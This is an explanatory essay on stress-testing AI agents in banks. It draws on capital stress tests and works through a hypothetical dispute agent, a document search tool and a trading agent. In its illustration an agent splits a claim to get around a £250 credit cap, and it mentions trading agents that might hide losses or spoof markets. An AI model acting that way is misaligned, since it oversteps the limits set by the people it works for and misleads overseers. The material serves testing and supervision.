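A shared scenario is worth copying. If ten banks give their dispute agents the same forged hotel booking, a supervisor can see which problems are limited to one bank and which they all share. But one scenario isn't enough. In 2023 the Fed's main scenario assumed falling interest rates, while rising rates were helping to bring down Silicon Valley Bank. Feldberg (2024), who covered several of the tested banks as a Fed analyst in 2009, told Congress that the tests should use several scenarios and be countercyclical, or harsher in good times. The Fed's scenario already has unemployment peaking at 10% or more, however healthy the economy is. An AI regime could likewise give a system harder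 cases after a year of good results, because staff may have stopped checking its work by then.

Keeping enough trained people to take over the agent's work is a smaller equivalent of the $700 billion, because it makes honest testing easier. A bank that has dismissed its disputes team will be reluctant to find out that it must switch the agent off.

Other features don't suit AI as well. In a capital test, every kind of loss reduces the same ratio, so a supervisor can compare a card lender with an investment bank. The dispute agent might overpay a customer by £50, invent a phone call or reveal someone's card number, and no single ratio captures all three. A regime needs a separate limit for each so that a high accuracy score can't make up for leaked data.

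AI systems also change faster than loan books. If a provider updates its model every month, an annual result is out of date for most of the year, so each result should apply to one version with one set of permissions. Leaked questions are also a bigger problem than in capital stress tests, because a bank that knows the capital scenario still has to buy or sell something to improve its result.

AI is easier to test than a bank in one respect, because testers can run a copy of the dispute agent through a worst-case day a thousand times and count the failures. The Fed has to estimate a bank's losses because it can't put the bank through a real recession.

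### Choices a regime has to make

Testing every AI system would catch tools that gain permissions unnoticed after launch, but it would also spread scarce testers across hundreds of harmless ones. A sensible compromise is to register every system, which might take an hour each, and require rigorous tests only for those that move money, decide claims or read documents from outsiders. The register should record permissions, so that testers reassess a harmless tool when someone connects it to the payment system.

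Deciding who should run the tests is harder. The firm knows its own tools and records and can start testing the day something changes, but it can also choose easy cases. The provider understands the model but not what the firm has connected to it. An independent company has less at stake, unless it depends on the firm for its next contract. Before 2008, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to securities whose issuers were paying them, and the forum post draws a parallel with AI auditors. Supervisors can compare firms and don't depend on them for business, but few have the staff to build such tests. The firm could run the tests while someone it did not choose reruns a random 5% of them. Supervisors did something similar in 2009 when they reviewed the banks' data and assumptions, which Barr says made the loss estimates more credible.

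Banks' trade associations sued the Fed in December 2024, arguing that it should publish its models and scenarios in draft for public comment. Their case against secret tests is that they may contain errors nobody can challenge, and that a bank can't plan for a standard it can't see. In October 2025 the Fed proposed letting banks see and comment on more of the test in advance (Bloomberg Law, *Stress Tests Give Banks More Say on Criteria in New Fed Plan*, 2025). Barr compares full disclosure to handing out exam questions beforehand, and expects banks to object to models that overstate their losses but keep quiet about those that understate them.

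The argument for secrecy is stronger for AI, because engineers can tune a system to known questions in an afternoon. But only the test cases need to be secret. Testers can publish the kinds of attack, the scoring rules and the pass thresholds, then release old test cases once they have replaced them.

The Fed aims for scenarios that are severe but plausible. Attackers have no reason to stay within what a committee finds plausible, so there is a case for harsher tests. Yet a test that every system fails can't separate good systems from bad ones, and may keep out systems that do better than staff. Testers can avoid choosing a single level of difficulty by making a test harder until the system fails, then reporting the level at which it failed. Banks do something similar in a reverse stress test, which starts from a large loss and asks what could cause it. For the dispute agent, the team might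 start from £50,000 missing after a bank holiday weekend and work backwards. That would lead them to ask how many cases the agent can open, a question they would reach more slowly by testing the £250 limit again.

Publishing test results puts pressure on weak firms and lets others learn from their mistakes, but it can also show criminals which firms to target. Only 5% of central banks reveal individual banks' stress test results, according to a headline on Central Banking's page, so the US practice of publishing them is unusual even for capital tests. For AI tests, a supervisor could disclose the general type of a flaw once the affected banks have fixed it, and publish results by bank only for measures that don't help an attacker, such as how often customers overturn the agent's decisions.

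A test without consequences is easy to ignore. But if failure brings a fine, a firm has a reason to look less hard, and if the result sets a capital requirement, the firm has a reason to fight over every detail. Barr would separate the stress test from capital requirements for this reason, and raise those requirements by other means so that banks don't end up holding less. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* describes a similar divide across eight fields. Aviation and medicine use strict tests before launch, which give strong assurance but adapt slowly. Cybersecurity and bank stress tests are used more to learn about risks than to trigger penalties. (Microsoft sells AI and would benefit from a lighter regime, but Judge's history broadly supports the description.)

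When an AI system fails a test, the natural consequence is to limit the work it can do. An agent that fails on foreign-currency claims would stop handling those claims until it passes, and the bank would face a penalty only if it hid or ignored the failure.

### Two proposals

*Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, a paper by the economist Francisco Rodríguez Fernández (2026) for the Spanish research foundation Funcas, proposes compulsory, independent testing of frontier models. National bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute would red-team each model before its maker could offer it to systemically important banks. Most such evaluations are now voluntary.

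This would mean that 40 banks didn't each have to test the same model for the same dangerous abilities, and the institutes may get access that a bank can't. But the institutes would need many more staff. Spain's AI supervisory agency had about 30 people in 2025, by the paper's count. Banks would also have to wait for new versions. If a provider released one every nine weeks and the check took six, banks would have each version for only three weeks before the next appeared. The check would miss faults that come from a bank's own set-up, such as claim-splitting, so it could supplement the bank's own tests but not replace them.

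Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, propose that supervisors put hypothetical events directly to firms' AI systems. A supervisor's AI would connect to each bank's AI, describe a shock and ask how it would respond, without seeing the bank's underlying data. The supervisor's AI would then add up the responses, work out their effect on the market, and ask again.

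Suppose the supervisor announces an imaginary 2% fall in bond prices. The banks' agents reply with the sales they would make, which would push prices down another 1.2%. The supervisor sends them the new price, and the next round of sales would lower it another 0.72%. If each round continues to be 60% as large as the one before, the total fall comes to 5%. If each round is larger than the last, the supervisor has found a tipping point before real trading reaches it.

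Danielsson and Uthemann think the supervisor could also test remedies this way, such as emergency lending. In a later article (2025) for the London School of Economics' Systemic Risk Centre, they suggest building on the Bank of England's 2024 system-wide exercise, in which firms could change their strategies as the scenario unfolded. Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee has also suggested adding AI scenarios to such exercises, according to QA Financial's *Standard Chartered legal head flags urgent push for AI stress testing*.

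Their earlier column, reposted by Naked Capitalism as *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2025), raises a good objection to this idea. It says that a bank can ask a candidate for a senior job how they would react in a hypothetical case, but that this doesn't work with AI because current systems can't explain their decisions well enough. The supervisor should instead send the shock to a working copy of each agent and record its orders, repeating the test several times because the results will vary. It would also have to check that the copy matches the live agent, because a bank could connect a more cautious one. The orders would reveal how each bank trades, so the link would need strong protection against thieves and rivals.

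### Cost, secrecy and false assurance

Testing would cost small firms the most for their size, because ruling out a given failure rate takes the same number of tests at a bank of any size. If a full programme costs £200,000, a bank with 100,000 disputes a year pays £2 per dispute in the first year, and a bank with 5,000 pays £40. Fifty small banks that buy the same agent could split the bill and pay £4,000 each, plus the cost of checking their own permissions and records. All 50 would then be exposed to any fault the test missed, so the group should change testers from time to time.

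A supervisor that collected every bank's test results would hold a list of ways to attack them. It can reduce this risk by collecting only the type and severity of each fault and leaving the working attacks at the bank, where an examiner can inspect them.

False assurance is harder to prevent. Van Loo (2022), in *Stress Testing Governance*, finds that exercises in many fields too often did little to improve readiness. US agencies rehearsed a pandemic spreading from China the year before COVID-19, and a hurricane hitting New Orleans months before Katrina. They had chosen the right scenarios, so better ones would not have helped much. A regime for AI should therefore track how many of the faults found in one round are still unfixed in the next. Each result should also list what the testers did not try.

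### An illustration: the dispute agent

The regime below is an example for the invented bank. No regulator requires it, and a real bank would need to choose its own numbers.

The bank first puts the agent in the middle of three risk tiers. The agent needs hard tests because it moves money and decides claims, but its payments are small and staff can reverse most of its mistakes within days. People who did not build the agent run the tests, and an outside company reruns 5% of them.

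| Step | Test | Pass threshold | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling | 100 unseen disputes, ten runs each, in the best set-up, then direct orders to get round every limit | Every way round a limit has a block in code | Engineers add the block and testers try again |
| Adversarial cases | 50 harmful goals, with 20 attempts at each | No attack reveals another customer's data or takes more than £250, and no more than two goals succeed at all | Repair, then retest with new variants |
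| Temptation tests | 20 situations that reward breaking a rule, 300 runs each | No situation produces violations in more than 1% of runs | Staff take over that kind of case |
| Shadow mode | 3,000 current disputes | No more than 20 valid claims wrongly rejected | The agent stays in shadow mode |
| Capped live trial | 1,000 disputes, 50 per working day, with credits of up to £100 each and £1,000 a day | No more than ten valid claims wrongly rejected, and no unexplained payments | The agent returns to shadow mode |

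The ceiling test has no minimum score for deciding disputes, because its purpose is to find out what the agent can do. How the agent responds to direct orders matters more than its score. If a tester tells it to get £900 to a customer by any means, it will split the claim into smaller ones. Engineers then cap total credits per purchase, and testers begin the adversarial tests with the repaired version.

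In the adversarial step, a goal counts as achieved if any of 20 attempts succeeds. Each temptation test has its own limit so that averaging can't hide a bad result in the hour before a deadline.

The shadow-mode threshold comes from comparing the agent with staff. Suppose staff wrongly reject a valid claim in 1% of disputes, and the bank wants good evidence that the agent does better. If the agent makes 20 errors in 3,000 disputes, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 0.97%. With 21 errors, the bound is just over 1%, so the agent passes only if it makes 20 or fewer. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has about a 92% chance of passing.

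If the bank checked only 1,000 disputes to save money, it could allow at most four errors while keeping the upper bound below 1%. The same agent would then fail more than half the time. A small test with a strict threshold rejects many good systems, so developers have as much reason as validators to want the larger test.

The larger test mostly requires staff time. If two experienced people each spend ten minutes on each of the 3,000 disputes, they need 1,000 hours in total. The five steps together involve about 12,000 runs of the agent, which would cost about $4,800 at the 40 cents a run assumed earlier.

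In the live trial, an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would exceed ten wrong rejections only about 1% of the time. An agent whose error rate had quadrupled with real customers would stay within that limit, also about 1% of the time. Staff review every rejection in time to correct it, so these errors should delay customers but not cost them money. If the trial goes well, the bank doubles the workload each month and reaches its full 400 disputes per working day in the fourth month.

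Before launch, the bank stops testing once the agent has met every threshold and another round would cost more than it would save. It also limits retries, because an agent with a 10% chance of passing a step by luck has a 27% chance of passing at least once in three tries (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27). After a third failure at the same step, the bank removes that kind of case from the agent's job.

The bank retests the agent whenever it gets a new model version, tool, permission or target, and after any serious failure in service. The bank keeps the old version running until the new one passes, if its contract with the provider allows. Otherwise the agent drops back to its trial limits, and staff have to take on about 350 extra disputes per working day. If the bank can't find those staff, it depends on the agent more than its managers may have realised.

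The board gets a two-page report covering the worst failure of each kind, the faults not yet fixed, what the testers did not try, and how close the agent came to each threshold. The supervisor gets the same report and the right to see the full records. Other banks are told about any new type of attack once the fault is fixed, but not the wording that made it work.

### A search tool and a trading agent

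The same regime would be far lighter for a tool that searches a bank's internal documents and much heavier for an agent that trades.

| | Document search tool | Trading agent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tier | Lowest | Highest |
| Capability ceiling | Only if the bank plans to add permissions | Full test, including whether the agent can profit by manipulating a simulated market |
| Adversarial cases | 200 attempts to obtain restricted files from a junior employee's account | False news, false prices, wrong records of holdings, and many copies trading at once |
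| Temptation tests | None | Inside tips, chances to spoof, and losses that the agent could hide |
| Before launch | 100 factual questions and a week's use by 20 staff | Simulated crashes and three months in shadow mode |
| Live trial | None | £100,000 of capital, with an automatic stop after a £2,000 loss |
| Main threshold | The tool reveals no restricted file | The worst simulated loss stays within a limit set in advance |
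| Extra retest trigger | A new collection of documents | A change in how the market behaves |

The search tool can't make payments, but it could show a junior employee the plans for a secret merger. The best protection is ordinary code that lets the tool search only documents the person asking is already allowed to open. The 200 attempts then check that the code works, and one person could run them in a day or two. If the bank later lets the tool send emails, the tool moves up a tier and the bank has to test it again.

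For the trading agent, average performance is a poor guide, because one bad hour can cost more than a year of small errors. Shadow mode won't help much. Danielsson and Uthemann describe crises as a one-in-a-thousand-day problem, and three months of shadow mode would cover about 63 trading days, with only about a 6% chance of including such a day (1 − 0.999^63 ≈ 0.06). Testing therefore has to rely mostly on simulated crashes, even though nobody can be sure they resemble the next real one.

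The bank would also run the trading agent through price falls of 2%, 5% and 10%, and tell the supervisor how much the agent sold each time, so that the supervisor could add up the figures from every bank. The other two systems wouldn't need this report.
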